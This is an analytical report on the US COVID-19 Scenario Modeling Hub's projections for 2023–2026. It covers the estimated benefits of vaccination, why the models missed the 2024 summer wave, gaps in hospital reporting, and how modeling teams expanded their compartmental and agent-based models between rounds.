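Eight teams projected hospital admissions and deaths from April 15, 2023, to April 15, 2025, a period twice as long as in any earlier round. The six scenarios combined two rates of immune escape, 20% and 50% a year, with three vaccine recommendations: no annual vaccine, one for people aged 65 and over, or one for everyone eligible. At 20% a year, a vaccine that was 65% effective against symptomatic infection in June 2023 would be 52% effective against the strains of June 2024, not counting waning immunity.

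Teams had to include seasonal changes in transmission but chose the timing and strength themselves. *Potential impact of annual vaccination with reformulated COVID-19 vaccines* reports that the ensemble's median peak fell in December in both years under all six scenarios.

To estimate the benefit of vaccination, the hub's researchers compared scenarios within each model and then pooled the differences, as they had in Round 9. They used a random-effects meta-analysis, which in its usual form is:

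```
pooled benefit = Σ w_i D_i / Σ w_i,    where w_i = 1 / (v_i + τ²)
```

D_i is model i's estimate of the number of admissions that vaccination prevents, v_i is the variance of that estimate, and τ² is the variance between models. If the models disagree widely, τ² is much larger than each v_i, and the models all get similar weights.

In projections with high immune escape, vaccinating everyone eligible prevented 431,000 admissions over two years (95% confidence interval 264,000 to 598,000), compared with 230,000 (104,000 to 355,000) for vaccinating only people aged 65 and over. Subtracting the ensemble's yearly medians for universal vaccination from those for no vaccination gives about 325,000. The meta-analysis behind the first two estimates uses each model's mean, which a few very large simulated epidemics can raise well above the median.

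The estimates were probably too high because the hub assumed that uptake would match the first booster campaign, which reached 65% of people aged 65 and over. In Round 18, the hub estimated that actual coverage in this age group was about 39% in 2023–24.

The evaluation found that the projections matched national admissions well up to mid-December 2023, except in September and October, when southern states had faster resurgences. It used the scenario with 50% annual immune escape and universal vaccination, which was judged closest to reality. The basis was that EG.5.1, the dominant variant in December, had 17% immune escape relative to the main variant in June, which was converted to about 40% a year. Compounding 17% over two half-years gives 31%, which is closer to the 20% scenario, so the 50% scenario was not clearly the better match.

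That comparison covered only eight of the 24 months. For the second year, the same scenario projected a median of 89,000 deaths, with a 90% interval of 64,000 to 182,000. *Respiratory Virus Activity*, by Silk, Prill and colleagues, reports 34,981 recorded deaths from July 2024 to June 2025. The two periods are offset by 11 weeks, but the recorded total is far below the interval. In the scenario with 20% escape, the interval started at 33,000 and narrowly included the recorded total.

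### What Round 18 projected

Round 18 covered April 28, 2024, to April 26, 2025, so the hub projected the same year a second time, with 12 more months of data. Nine teams took part. The two rates of immune escape stayed the same, but the narrower vaccine recommendation now included younger people with underlying conditions. Teams assumed that the vaccine would be 75% effective against hospitalization when it became available on September 1, and that uptake would match 2023–24 levels.

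*Scenario Projections of COVID-19 Burden in the US, 2024-2025* gives these totals for the year, with 95% projection intervals:

| Scenario | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% escape, no recommendation | 931,000 (500,000–1.3 million) | 62,000 (18,000–115,000) |
| 50% escape, everyone eligible | 814,000 (400,000–1.2 million) | 54,000 (17,000–98,000) |
| 20% escape, everyone eligible | 550,000 (296,000–832,000) | 42,000 (13,000–72,000) |

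The middle row was the most similar to the previous year's conditions. The benefits of vaccination with 50% escape, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

| Comparison | Admissions prevented | Deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk groups instead of nobody | 76,000 (34,000–118,000) | 7,000 (3,000–11,000) |
| Everyone eligible instead of nobody | 104,000 (55,000–153,000) | 9,000 (4,000–14,000) |
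| Everyone eligible instead of high-risk groups | 28,000 (13,000–43,000) | 2,000 (800–3,000) |

Vaccinating high-risk groups reduced admissions by 8% with 50% escape and 11% with 20% escape. Vaccinating everyone eligible reduced them by 11% and 15%.

About 11,000 of the 28,000 extra admissions prevented by a universal recommendation were among people aged 65 and over, who would be offered the vaccine either way. They benefited because vaccinated younger people infected fewer of them. This part of the estimate depends on assumptions about how well the vaccine prevents infection and transmission, which the hub left to each team.

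The two recommendations differ by 28,000 projected admissions, about 3% of the projected total, and the interval around that total is 800,000 wide. The projections can therefore help in choosing between them only if the difference between scenarios is much more reliable than the total. The researchers argue that it is, and say their work is valuable for comparing vaccination strategies rather than for forecasting.

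### The summer wave of 2024

In all six scenarios, the ensemble projected that admissions would rise in late summer and peak between mid-December and mid-January. The summer increase was larger with 50% escape, but the projected burden was still highest in winter.

Instead, the summer wave was larger than the winter wave. Silk and colleagues report that the share of tests that were positive peaked at 17.9% in the week ending August 10, 2024, and reached only 6.7% at the winter peak in early January. Recorded deaths and state hospital data also showed a notable summer wave and a smaller winter one.

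CDC expected a larger winter wave even after seeing the summer one. That autumn, the agency said that population immunity might have fallen and that the trend of the previous four years suggested a higher winter peak, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *What to expect from virus season*.

### Steady and irregular immune escape

The Round 18 researchers attribute much of the miss to the timing of immune escape. They had told teams to model escape either as a constant process or as at least four small steps a year. By their estimates, variants with high immune escape arrived at irregular intervals: XBB.1.5 in December 2022, JN.1 in December 2023 and KP.3.1.1 in the summer of 2024. The variant that spread in the summer of 2023 had relatively low escape, and XEC, in the winter of 2024, had very little.

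The effect of a year's immune escape depends heavily on how it is spread over the year. Suppose R0 is 3 and 70% of people are protected against infection. Each case infects 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 others, so infections are falling. If one variant with 50% escape arrives, protection drops to 35% and each case infects 1.95 others. If the same escape comes in four equal steps, the first lowers protection to 59%, and each case infects 1.23 others. People who catch the virus regain some immunity before the next step. A single burst can therefore cause a large wave at any time of year, while small steps produce gentler growth whose timing depends more on waning and the seasons.

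The evidence for bursts of immune escape is suggestive but indirect. The researchers inferred escape from how fast each variant displaced its predecessor in New York and California, assuming that all variants were equally transmissible. As the Omicron rounds showed, immune escape cannot be distinguished from higher transmissibility by growth alone. KP.3.1.1 was a descendant of JN.1, and Silk and colleagues describe 2024–25 as the first season without a major strain replacement. The summer wave may therefore have been caused as much by waning immunity as by a new burst of escape.

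### How a model can mistake bursts for seasons

A model with steady immune escape can reproduce past waves only through some other mechanism. Suppose transmission does not vary by season and R0 is 2.5. Protection is normally 60% but drops to 45% during a burst of immune escape, so each case infects an average of 1 other person in normal times and 1.38 during a burst. Bursts occur in two successive winters, and the next one occurs in summer.

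Now fit a model that holds protection at 52.5% all year. To match the data, it needs transmission to be 16% above average in winter and 16% below average in summer:

| | Past winters | Past summers | Next summer | Next winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst of immune escape | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| People infected per case, actual | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 1.00 |
| People infected per case, fitted model | 1.38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.38 |

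The model fits the past perfectly but predicts the next year's highs and lows in reverse. The problem would not be detectable in the past data, because the bursts and the seasons coincided in those years. A seasonal curve with two peaks would not solve it, since it would still repeat whatever pattern the bursts had followed.

The Round 18 researchers acknowledge that fitted seasonal effects may have compensated for the assumption of steady immune escape, and that this could exaggerate later increases. They did not measure how much of the error came from this compensation. Real seasonal effects probably exist too, so a fitted seasonal curve may combine them with the compensation.

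This miss combines several kinds of error. The scenarios specified a pattern of immune escape that did not occur, and that pattern may have led teams to estimate the wrong seasonal parameters. A model limited to steady escape also lacks the structure to produce bursts. The hub's scenarios could have bracketed the year's total escape and still missed the wave, because none of them varied when the escape happened.

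One alternative is to treat the date of the next burst as unknown. One of the two scenarios in CDC's *2026 COVID-19 Summer Outlook* (2026) introduced a variant with moderate immune escape, and introductions peaked on a different random day between June 15 and September 13 in each simulation. The simulated waves therefore came on many different dates, although a weekly median across simulations can flatten them.

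The other scenario had no such variant. Long gaps between major variants are clearly possible. A September 2026 summary from the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) reports that XFG, another JN.1 descendant, had been the most common variant since August 2025. JN.1's descendants were therefore still dominant more than two years after it took over.

### Why the death projections still had good coverage

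In the Round 18 scenarios with a universal recommendation, the 95% intervals for weekly deaths contained close to 95% of observations, despite the wrong timing. This looks like a major improvement over the hub's first 14 public rounds, in which the ensemble's coverage for deaths was 78%.

Wide intervals probably account for much of it. In the scenario closest to the previous year's conditions, the interval for total deaths ran from 17,000 to 98,000, or about 330 to 1,900 a week if spread evenly over the year. An interval that wide could contain a large summer wave and a small winter one, or the reverse. The median was 54,000 deaths, about one and a half times the 35,000 that Silk and colleagues count for a 12-month period starting two months later. The median projection was therefore too high as well as mistimed, but the interval was wide enough to include the outcome.

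Wide intervals are appropriate when nobody knows when the next wave will come, and coverage near 95%, rather than 100%, suggests that these intervals were not much too wide overall. An evaluator could test whether the ensemble's seasonal pattern made its projections more useful by comparing their weighted interval scores with those of a flat projection that had the same yearly total and intervals of similar width.

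### Missing hospital data

The hub could not properly score its national projections of hospital admissions for the summer of 2024, when the ensemble missed a wave. Reporting to CDC's National Healthcare Safety Network paused from May 4 to November 1, and fewer than 75% of hospitals submitted new data, so national hospital data were poorer for this wave than for any other. The researchers had to rely on death records and on states with their own reporting systems.

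A reporting gap is a form of distribution shift, because the same epidemic produces different data. Suppose a group of similar hospitals admits 1,000 patients a week and 90% of the hospitals report, so the count is 900. If admissions then rise to 1,400 but only 60% of the hospitals report, the count falls to 840. A team that fitted its model to these counts would infer that the epidemic was shrinking, although admissions had risen by 40%.

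CDC tried to fill the gap with data on emergency department visits. Its modelers used data from April 2023 to April 2024 to learn how visits related to admissions in each state and age group, then used later visits to estimate admissions. CDC later found that the relationship had changed. For its summer 2026 model, it left out estimates for dates after December 2024 in nearly every state.

The method meant to fix the first distribution shift caused this second one. If 100 visits once corresponded to 20 admissions but now correspond to 12, the old formula overstates admissions by two-thirds. The ratio could change because the illness becomes milder, hospitals test fewer patients or people seek care differently.

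CDC also estimates national totals by scaling up data from a separate network of hospitals, which covers about 10% of the US population, according to its *Preliminary Estimates of COVID-19 Burden*. How accurate a projection looks may therefore depend on which of the three measures an evaluator chooses.

### Round 19 and the 2025–26 season

In Round 19, the hub added the timing of vaccination as a scenario axis. A summer wave can arrive before an autumn campaign starts, so an earlier campaign might prevent more admissions. The five scenarios ran from April 2025 to April 2026. One had no vaccination, and the other four combined two recommendations (for high-risk groups or for everyone eligible) with two starting dates.

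*EpiNarrate* (Datta, Venkatramanan and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written summaries of the hub's results, reproduces the scenario table. In the scenarios, vaccination started on either August 15 or June 29, and the vaccine was initially 45% effective against hospitalization. With a universal recommendation, coverage reached about 22% of adults and 44% of people aged 65 and over. According to the hub's *Vaccination Coverage* file, the scenarios with the June start used the previous season's uptake curves moved seven weeks earlier, so they assumed people would be as willing to be vaccinated in July as they had been in September.

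Nande and colleagues report the effect of each step on hospital admissions:

| Step | Admissions prevented | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinating high-risk groups from mid-August | 90,000 | 53,000 to 126,000 |
| Extending vaccination to everyone eligible | 26,000 more | 14,000 to 39,000 |
| Also starting in late June | 15,000 more | −3,000 to 33,000 |

The interval for an earlier start includes zero, so the models leave open the possibility that it would not help.

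US policy did not match any of the scenarios. On August 27, 2025, the Food and Drug Administration approved the updated vaccines only for people aged 65 and over and for younger people with a high-risk condition. In October, CDC replaced its general recommendation with individual decisions made with a health professional. The closest scenario was vaccination of high-risk groups from mid-August, but the approval came too late for that start date and for the late-June one.

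Uptake was also lower than the hub had assumed. CDC puts coverage in 2025–26 at 33.5% of people aged 65 and over, about three-quarters of the assumed level. Forecasters in Metaculus' *Respiratory Outlook Update October 2025* (2025) had expected lower coverage, partly because of changes in CDC's recommendations. But the vaccine seems to have worked somewhat better than assumed. Pharmacy Times (2026) reports an early estimate of 53% effectiveness against hospitalization in this age group, although the median time since vaccination was only six to seven weeks. If the benefit is proportional to both coverage and effectiveness, the two errors largely cancel, and the estimate of admissions prevented falls from 90,000 to about 80,000.

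The size of the epidemic makes a larger difference. Datta and colleagues quote the hub's finding that vaccinating high-risk groups reduced admissions by 13%, which implies about 690,000 admissions without vaccination and 600,000 with it. CDC estimates 120,000 to 250,000 admissions from October 2025 through May 2026. The hub's total would therefore require at least 350,000 in the preceding five months, but the summer peak was only 30% higher than the winter peak, so the true total was probably well below 600,000. If the total without vaccination were 450,000, a 13% reduction would prevent about 59,000 admissions, not 90,000.

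### CDC's own scenarios for 2025–26

CDC published two scenarios of its own in August 2025. One had no new variant with significant immune escape, and the other had a variant with moderate escape arriving around November 1. RT Magazine reported that CDC projected weekly admissions to peak at 3.8 to 5.9 per 100,000 people without the variant and 6.7 to 9.5 with it.

CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation* compares these projections with what happened. The median projected peak was January 10, 2026, in both scenarios. The observed peak came about a week earlier and reached 2.0 per 100,000, less than half the previous winter's 4.2. The projected and observed rates come from different data sources, so their ratio is only approximate, but CDC still concludes that its model overestimated the peak.

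The accurate timing is not strong evidence for the model, because repeating the previous winter's peak date, the week ending January 4, 2025, would have been at least as accurate. The highest admissions of the 2025–26 outlook year also came before the respiratory season began in October. The summer wave reached 2.6 per 100,000 in the week ending September 6, soon after the outlook's release.

CDC suggests that the winter wave was small because the summer wave had left more people immune, no new variant with extensive immune escape had spread, illness was less severe, or hospitals tested and reported less. The absence of such a variant explains why the higher scenario did not happen, but it cannot explain the error in the lower scenario, whose main assumption came true but whose projected peak was still roughly two to three times the observed one. That error must come from the model, its other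 assumptions or the data.

Immunity from the summer wave is a plausible cause, and the regional pattern supports it. In its summer 2026 outlook, CDC notes that many regions now have one wave a year instead of two. The South and West had little COVID-19 in the winter of 2025–26, so CDC expected fewer people there to have recent immunity and projected more transmission in the summer. In August, Deseret News (2026) reported high levels of the virus in wastewater in Texas and Mississippi and moderate levels in California and Hawaii. All four states are in the regions where CDC had projected more transmission, but four states are too few to test the projection well.

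The regional pattern also makes a national COVID-19 season harder to define. If half the country has a wave each summer and the other half has one each winter, the national curve will have two peaks a year even though each region has only one. A model fitted to the national curve could then wrongly project two waves a year in every region.

Lower severity and reduced testing are harder to distinguish. Both reduce recorded admissions per infection, so they can produce identical hospital data. But the difference matters to hospitals, because only milder illness frees beds.

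### When differences between scenarios are reliable

The Round 18 researchers accept that the summer wave may have led them to overestimate the number of admissions that vaccination prevented. But they expect the relative differences between vaccine recommendations to remain robust. Their argument is strongest for errors that affect every scenario equally. Leaving aside indirect protection, the share of a year's admissions that vaccination prevents is:

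```
share prevented = Σ h(t) × c(t) × e(t)
```

Here h(t) is the share of the year's admissions that would occur in week t without vaccination, c(t) is coverage that week, and e(t) is the vaccine's remaining effectiveness. The formula does not include the size of the epidemic, so if a model projects twice as many admissions in every week, the number prevented doubles but the percentage prevented stays the same.

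Timing matters because a vaccine cannot prevent admissions that have already happened. Suppose 40% of the people at risk get a vaccine that is 50% effective, so it prevents 20% of admissions after the campaign. Vaccination then prevents 14% of the year's admissions if 70% of them come after the campaign, but only 8% if a large summer wave reduces that share to 40%. In a year with 600,000 admissions, the number prevented falls from 84,000 to 48,000. A summer wave may reduce the benefit further by giving many people immunity just before they are vaccinated.

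The comparison between recommendations can still hold. If universal vaccination prevents 1.4 times as many admissions as vaccinating high-risk groups, and both campaigns start on the same date, a summer wave reduces both benefits by about the same factor, so the ratio stays close to 1.4. But the difference in the number of admissions prevented shrinks, which matters if a committee is weighing that difference against the cost of millions of doses.

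A comparison between starting dates has no such protection. Suppose that when the typical summer patient falls ill, a campaign starting in mid-August has reached 10% of its eventual coverage and one starting in late June has reached 50%. By winter, both have full coverage, but the vaccine retains 80% of its initial effect after the later campaign and 65% after the earlier one. The table shows the benefit as a percentage of what full coverage and undiminished protection all year would achieve:

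| Share of admissions in summer | Mid-August start | Late-June start |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 66% | 62% |
| 40% | 52% | 59% |
| 60% | 38% | 56% |

The earlier campaign is worse than the later one when 20% of admissions come in summer, equal at about 27%, and much better at 60%. A model that puts the main wave in the wrong season can therefore lead to the wrong starting date, even if its total admissions and vaccine effectiveness are correct. An error like Round 18's would most affect results such as Round 19's estimate that an earlier start would prevent 15,000 admissions.

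Errors in the vaccine assumptions do not cancel either, because they affect only the scenarios with vaccination. Between Rounds 18 and 19, the hub lowered the vaccine's assumed initial effectiveness against hospitalization from 75% to 45%, while assumed coverage of people aged 65 and over rose only from 39% to 44%. Multiplying coverage by effectiveness suggests that the direct benefit in this group should have fallen by about a third. Yet the projected reduction in admissions from vaccinating high-risk groups rose from 8% or 11%, depending on immune escape, to 13%. Slower waning, different wave timing or stronger indirect protection could each explain the rise, and uncertainty in the estimates may explain part of it. The estimated benefit depends heavily on assumptions outside the scenario axes.

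Good interval coverage for deaths does not confirm any of these estimated benefits. Howerton and Lessler's methods may be easier to apply to Round 19 than to the early rounds, because the hub gave teams a separate vaccination coverage curve for each state. Researchers would have to account for when each state had its summer wave, since two states with the same vaccination coverage could get very different benefits if one had its wave before vaccination and the other after.

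## How teams rebuilt their models between rounds

As the hub's questions moved from vaccine supply to new variants, waning immunity and boosters, its teams changed their models in each round. Some changes needed only new parameter values, but others needed new states or flows because the old equations had no relevant parameter to adjust. The four-group model of susceptible (S), exposed (E), infectious (I) and recovered (R) people is small enough to show why.

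### Extending a four-group model

In the original equations, people leave S only by catching the disease. Vaccination protects them without an infection, so the model needs a new group, V, and a flow into it. It also needs a flow from V to E, because some vaccinated people still catch the virus:

```
dS/dt = −β S I / N − v(t)
dV/dt =  v(t) − (1 − e) β V I / N
dE/dt =  β S I / N + (1 − e) β V I / N − σ E
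```

Here v(t) is the number of people vaccinated per day and e is the vaccine's effectiveness against infection. Without V, a modeler could lower β to match falling cases during a vaccination campaign, but the refitted model would project the same epidemic at 70% coverage as at 80%.

These equations describe a "leaky" vaccine, which lowers each vaccinated person's risk at every exposure. An "all-or-nothing" vaccine protects some people completely and the rest not at all. Suppose everyone has had a vaccine that is 60% effective, R0 is 5 and infection gives lasting immunity. Each case infects 2 others at first under either assumption. The wave then infects 32% of the population if the vaccine is all-or-nothing and 80% if it is leaky, because with a leaky vaccine, people who escape infection at one exposure are still at risk at the next.

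Modeling a second variant requires splitting E and I, so that each variant has its own β. Suppose 95 of 100 current infections are with an old variant that spreads to 0.8 others per case, and 5 are with a new one that spreads to 1.28. The average is 0.82, so a model with a single β projects a steady decline, to 14 infections after ten generations. With the variants separated, infections fall for six generations and then rise, reaching 69 after ten. Refitting the single β would correct the projection only after the rise appeared in the data.

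If past infection protects only partly against the new variant, the recovered group has to split as well. People who have recovered from variant 1 (R1) need a route to infection with variant 2:

```
flow from R1 to E2 = x β2 R1 I2 / N
```

The factor x represents the new variant's immune escape. Raising β2 instead of x can reproduce the variant's early growth but, as the Omicron rounds showed, can give a very different final epidemic size. From this step on, the model must track people's immune histories, which is the main reason later models grew so large.

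Waning immunity adds a flow out of the immune groups. Moving people back to the susceptible group (S) would erase their remaining protection against severe disease, so they need a separate group. Suppose 2% of infected people with no past immunity need hospital care, compared with 0.8% of those whose immunity has waned. If half of all infections are in people with no past immunity, the average risk of hospitalization is 1.4%. If that share falls to 10%, the average risk is 0.92%, and a model that still uses 1.4% projects about 50% too many admissions.

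To represent boosters, a model needs flows that return vaccinated people, recovered people and people whose immunity has waned to high protection. The existing vaccination flow moves only people in the susceptible group, S, so raising the vaccination rate, v(t), would only empty that group sooner. If booster eligibility depends on earlier doses, the model also has to separate people by how many doses they have had.

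Finally, to project the effect of recommending a vaccine only to high-risk people, a model has to divide each age group by risk. Suppose 30% of an age group is at high risk and accounts for 80% of its admissions. A vaccine that halves the risk of admission reaches 20% of the high-risk people, or 6% of the whole group. Leaving aside indirect protection, a model with risk groups projects 8% fewer admissions. A model without them gives the same doses to people of average risk and projects only 3% fewer. A modeler can adjust the overall admission ratio to match past totals, but that does not show who should get the doses.

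CDC's model for its 2025–26 outlook had age groups but no risk groups, so it could not represent high-risk adults under 65 directly. Instead, CDC made a share of 18- to 64-year-olds eligible for vaccination, equal to the share with relevant conditions, and assumed that they would be vaccinated at the same rate as in 2024–25. The number of doses was roughly right, but the model treated the people who received them as having the average risk for their age group, not high risk. The risk groups that CDC added for summer 2026 could correct this.

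### How quickly compartments multiply

Each new characteristic that a model tracks multiplies the number of compartments. A model with 4 disease states, 5 age groups and 3 vaccination states has 4 × 5 × 3 = 60 compartments. If it also records which of four variants each person has had, there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible infection histories, and the total rises to 960. A fifth variant would double that to 1,920.

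The total depends on how much of each person's history the modeler keeps:

| Record of past infections | Possible histories | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60 |
| Most recent variant only | 5 | 300 |
| Which of four variants | 16 | 960 |
| Which variants, and in what order | 65 | 3,900 |

Even these totals are too low, because the model must also track which variant people in E and I currently have. That raises the 960 compartments to as many as 2,400, and splitting the population into two risk groups would double that to 4,800. The model then has to run for every state, scenario and set of parameter values.

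Computers can handle models of roughly this size. The Johns Hopkins Infectious Disease Dynamics Group's software can run hundreds of compartments in each of thousands of connected populations, according to the group's *flepiMoP documentation*. Memory usually limits the number of compartments, while the processor determines how long each run takes.

A model that tracks past infections and vaccinations needs data that are hard to find. No survey shows how many people in their sixties in Ohio have had two vaccine doses, then Delta, then BA.2, so a team has to estimate such numbers from its own simulation of the pandemic so far. The model also needs a value for how well infection with each variant protects against every other. A model with four variants needs 12 of these values, and one with eight needs 56. Porebski and colleagues relied on a laboratory study that covered only people previously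 infected with BA.1, and they say this probably led them to overestimate immune escape.

### What teams leave out

The most common way to shrink a model is to leave out part of people's infection and vaccination history. In CDC's 2025–26 model, which has eight strains, a person's immunity depends only on their most recent infection or vaccination and the time since then. The model's categories for age, vaccination, strain and immunity give up to 640 compartments per state, but recording every combination of past strains would take more than 20,000. The drawback is that someone recovering from a fourth infection gets the same protection as someone recovering from a first. The model does reflect that a booster adds little for someone who has just recovered, because a dose moves people to the high-immunity level whatever their level was before.

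Modelers can also restrict the order of infections. *Long-term monitoring of SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and variants in Ethiopia* (2024) describes a model that tracks sequences of up to four infections or vaccinations but excludes those in which someone catches an earlier variant after a later one. A second model in the same study groups people by antibody level instead. This keeps the number of groups manageable however many infections people have, but two people with the same antibody level may have had different variants and be protected against different ones.

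The University of Virginia team assumed that infection with a newer strain protects against an older strain just as well as infection with the older strain does. For seven strains, this cuts the number of cross-protection values from 42 to 21. It also prevents old strains from returning in the model, and the team had seen no such return in the data.

Teams also simplified how variants compete. For known variants, the Virginia model usually divided each day's new infections to match the observed or assumed share of each strain. This kept the mix of strains realistic, but the model could not show whether one strain would overtake another when run this way. For the hypothetical variant in Round 13, the team had no shares to impose, so it introduced a few infections with the variant and let it spread freely.

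Transmissibility and immune escape are hard to tell apart, and CDC and Virginia handled this in opposite ways. Virginia usually specified the immune escape and let the fitted transmission rate account for any difference in transmissibility. CDC gives all variants since winter 2023 the same R0 and estimates each one's immune escape. If a recent variant was slightly more transmissible, CDC's estimate of its escape will be too high, and the model will project too many reinfections.

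### What changed and what stayed

The Virginia team's model shows how quickly the number of strains could grow. Porebski and colleagues list these versions:

| Round | Strains | Vaccine doses | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 and 12 | 2 | 3 | Immunity depends on doses and infecting strain |
| 13 | 3 | 3 | Waning set by the scenario; seasonal transmission |
| 14 | 4 | 4 | BA.4 and BA.5 separated from earlier Omicron strains |
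| 15 | 6 | 4 | BA.1, BA.2 and BA.2.12 separated |
| 16 | 7 | 4 | Two groups of newer Omicron strains |

Some scenarios excluded some of these strains. In Round 16, for example, two scenarios left out the variants with the most immune escape. The team set those strains' transmissibility to zero in these scenarios instead of building a smaller model, so every scenario used the same equations, as structural consistency requires.

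Other parts of the model stayed the same. It simulated each state separately, with no travel between states. The team fitted one transmission rate per week to reported cases and calculated hospital admissions and deaths afterwards. Because the model had no age groups, the team had to approximate scenarios about vaccinating particular age groups by adjusting the results.

SIkJalpha, the University of Southern California's model, went through similar changes with a different design. Srivastava (2022), in *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections*, calculates new cases from the cases of the previous two weeks:

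```
new cases on day t = S(t)/N × [ β1 × cases in the past 7 days
                              + β2 × cases in the 7 days before ]
```

A linear regression estimates β1 and β2, giving more weight to recent data. Vaccination, past infections and waning immunity affect transmission only through S(t), the number of susceptible people. Srivastava could therefore rebuild the calculation of S(t) several times without changing the regression.

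Until July 2021, the model assumed that infection gave full, permanent immunity and that vaccines protected each person either completely or not at all. Srivastava then added waning, at first with a constant chance of losing protection each day. This method has only one parameter, so it generally cannot match both a scenario's average duration of immunity and the protection that vaccine trials measured after two months. In the autumn, Srivastava replaced it with a gamma distribution, which has two parameters.

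Omicron forced a larger change in December 2021. The earlier version had allowed for only one infection after immunity, an approximation that failed as reinfections became common. The new version has 12 types of state, such as "infected once" or "boosted after an infection," and also records age group, the last infecting variant and the date of the last event. This allows the number of susceptible people to differ by variant.

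### Keeping the model out of the code

Frequent redesign can also introduce programming errors, so some teams moved the description of the disease into a separate file. In the Johns Hopkins group's flepiMoP, which began in early 2020 as the COVID Scenario Modeling Pipeline, a user lists the states, transitions and parameters in a configuration file, and the software builds and runs the model without new code. The software changed during the pandemic to handle new epidemic dynamics, interventions and outputs (Lemaitre, Loo and colleagues, 2024, *flepiMoP*).

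Researchers at the University of North Carolina and Johns Hopkins are still developing this approach and released version 0.3.0 of ACCIDDA's *flepimop2* in June 2026. ACCIDDA's *Vaccination Campaign Scenario Grid Example* starts with five states: susceptible, infectious, recovered, hospitalized and dead. The user adds a vaccination axis with three values (unvaccinated, protected and waned), which can turn the five states into 15. The model is much quicker to write this way, but the user still has to decide which transitions make sense and find values for them.

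An agent-based model stores a separate record for each simulated person, so tracking another past infection adds one entry to each record instead of doubling the number of compartments. The amount of computation depends on the number of people and contacts. *Role of heterogeneity* (Chen, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024) presents a national model of this kind for the hub. Its simulation engine, which the team describes in *Epihiper*, handles networks of around 100 million people and contributed to nine COVID-19 rounds.

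Even this model needed redesign. The team started with states for people infected without symptoms, then added states for vaccination, waning immunity and multiple variants. Like flepiMoP, Epihiper keeps the disease model and interventions in files outside the source code. The team says this let them keep up with increasingly complex policy questions without changing or retesting the simulator. The files can still contain mistakes, but an epidemiologist can check them without reading the code.

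The Florida team started instead with an agent-based model of a disease spread by insects or similar carriers. Pillai and colleagues adapted it for a respiratory virus, adding more detailed surveillance data and new behavioral responses. They conclude that simpler models are more appropriate early in a crisis, when evidence is limited, and that detailed ones become more useful as evidence accumulates and policy questions get narrower.

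### Computing time and staff time

Some models needed little computing time. SIkJalpha's December 2021 design takes about 25 seconds on a 32-core server to run all US states with one set of assumptions. Srivastava typically combined 50 to 300 sets, which would take between 20 minutes and about two hours to run one after another. The model spends most of that time reconstructing who was susceptible, starting from January 2020. Srivastava sped this up by using weekly instead of daily updates, and had earlier moved the scenario work from a two-core desktop to the server.

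The Virginia team ran 420 combinations of parameter values, covering the share of infections reported and the timing of infection and testing. It then varied future transmission five times for each combination, giving up to 2,100 trajectories. The team did not vary waning, so its intervals left out an uncertainty that strongly affected Round 13.

Staff time could be scarcer than computing time. Automation allowed Srivastava, the sole author of one model, to supply five forecasting and scenario hubs, but it also let an error persist. The model assumed that hospital admissions came at least a week after reported cases, although in most weeks the two moved together. This made its US hospital forecasts worse until Srivastava removed the lag in February 2022. The paper says that someone checking the charts each week could have found the problem sooner.

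### Can a flexible transmission rate replace redesign?

Modelers might avoid some of this work by letting the transmission rate change over time and refitting it every week. Porebski and colleagues make a good practical case for this approach. Their single "catch-all" rate absorbed changes in behavior, policy and the virus, so the team could keep producing updates without rebuilding the model each time.

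This approach can fit almost any past epidemic. If n(t) is the number of new infections on day t, rearranging the transmission term in the four-group model gives:

```
β(t) = n(t) × N / [ S(t) × I(t) ]
```

A team can match each day's infections exactly by adjusting the transmission rate, β(t), whatever share of people it assumes is susceptible. A close fit is therefore not evidence that the assumed share is correct.

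Immunity and new variants mattered less in the first year of the pandemic. *Projecting COVID-19 intensive care admissions for policy advice* (2024) describes a Dutch model covering February 2020 to January 2021, when most people were susceptible and changes in contact behavior drove the waves. The researchers say that for later periods the model would need to add compartments for vaccinated people and account for loss of immunity and changes in transmissibility and immune escape.

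Porebski and colleagues compared their fitted rate with each variant's share over time to test what the rate had captured. For Alpha, it implied a transmission advantage of 58% over the original virus, within the published range of 56% to 63%. The estimate for Delta, 153%, was also within the published range. But for Gamma, which never exceeded 32% of infections in any state, the rate implied a 12% disadvantage, while published estimates put its advantage at 70% to 140%. The rate could recover a variant's effect after the variant became dominant, but was unreliable for variants that stayed in the minority.

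A scenario needs a rule for how the transmission rate, β, will change. Suppose a vaccination campaign will protect another 10% of the population, all of them susceptible, and the modeler wants to represent this by lowering β. The right reduction is 25% if 40% of the population is susceptible now, but 50% if only 20% is. The modeler therefore has to know how many people are susceptible, which requires the vaccination and immunity structure that a flexible β was supposed to replace.

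Immune escape creates the same problem. A 30% rise in transmissibility raises the transmission rate, β, by 30%, but the effect of 30% immune escape depends on how many people are immune and how recently they gained immunity. The Virginia team's model already had a flexible transmission rate, but the team still added separate immunity groups when Omicron arrived.

A model that represents immunity in detail can still give wrong results if it reuses a fitted transmission rate in a different situation. *Estimating Population Immunity and Impact of COVID-19 Vaccination* (2025) reconstructs transmission rates in Washington State and Oregon from infections and hospitalizations, then uses those rates to simulate the same period without vaccines. The model includes immunity and how it wanes, so it can calculate how many more people would have been susceptible. But with many more people in hospital,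 the public would probably have been more cautious. Holding the rates fixed leaves out that response and could exaggerate the number of infections that vaccines prevented.

The flexible rate is therefore useful when added to a model's structure, but it is a poor replacement for that structure. It works best over a few weeks, when the causes of transmission are unlikely to change much, or for influences that are the same in every scenario.

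### Ways to represent behavior

Behavior is the hardest influence to replace with an explicit mechanism. Porebski and colleagues found that transmission tended to rise after mask use fell, and that mask use tended to decline about four weeks after transmission fell. These are correlations, but they are consistent with behavior and the epidemic affecting each other.

A modeler can represent this in at least three ways. One is to multiply β by an outside measure of contact, such as phone mobility data. Another is to divide susceptible people into cautious and less cautious groups, with flows between them that depend on recent deaths or infections. A simpler version keeps one group and reduces β directly as deaths rise:

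```
β(t) = β0 / [ 1 + D(t)/D* ]
```

D(t) is the number of deaths per day, and D* is the number at which people cut transmission by half. If each case would infect 2 others without precautions, infections level off when daily deaths reach D*, at least until immunity builds up.

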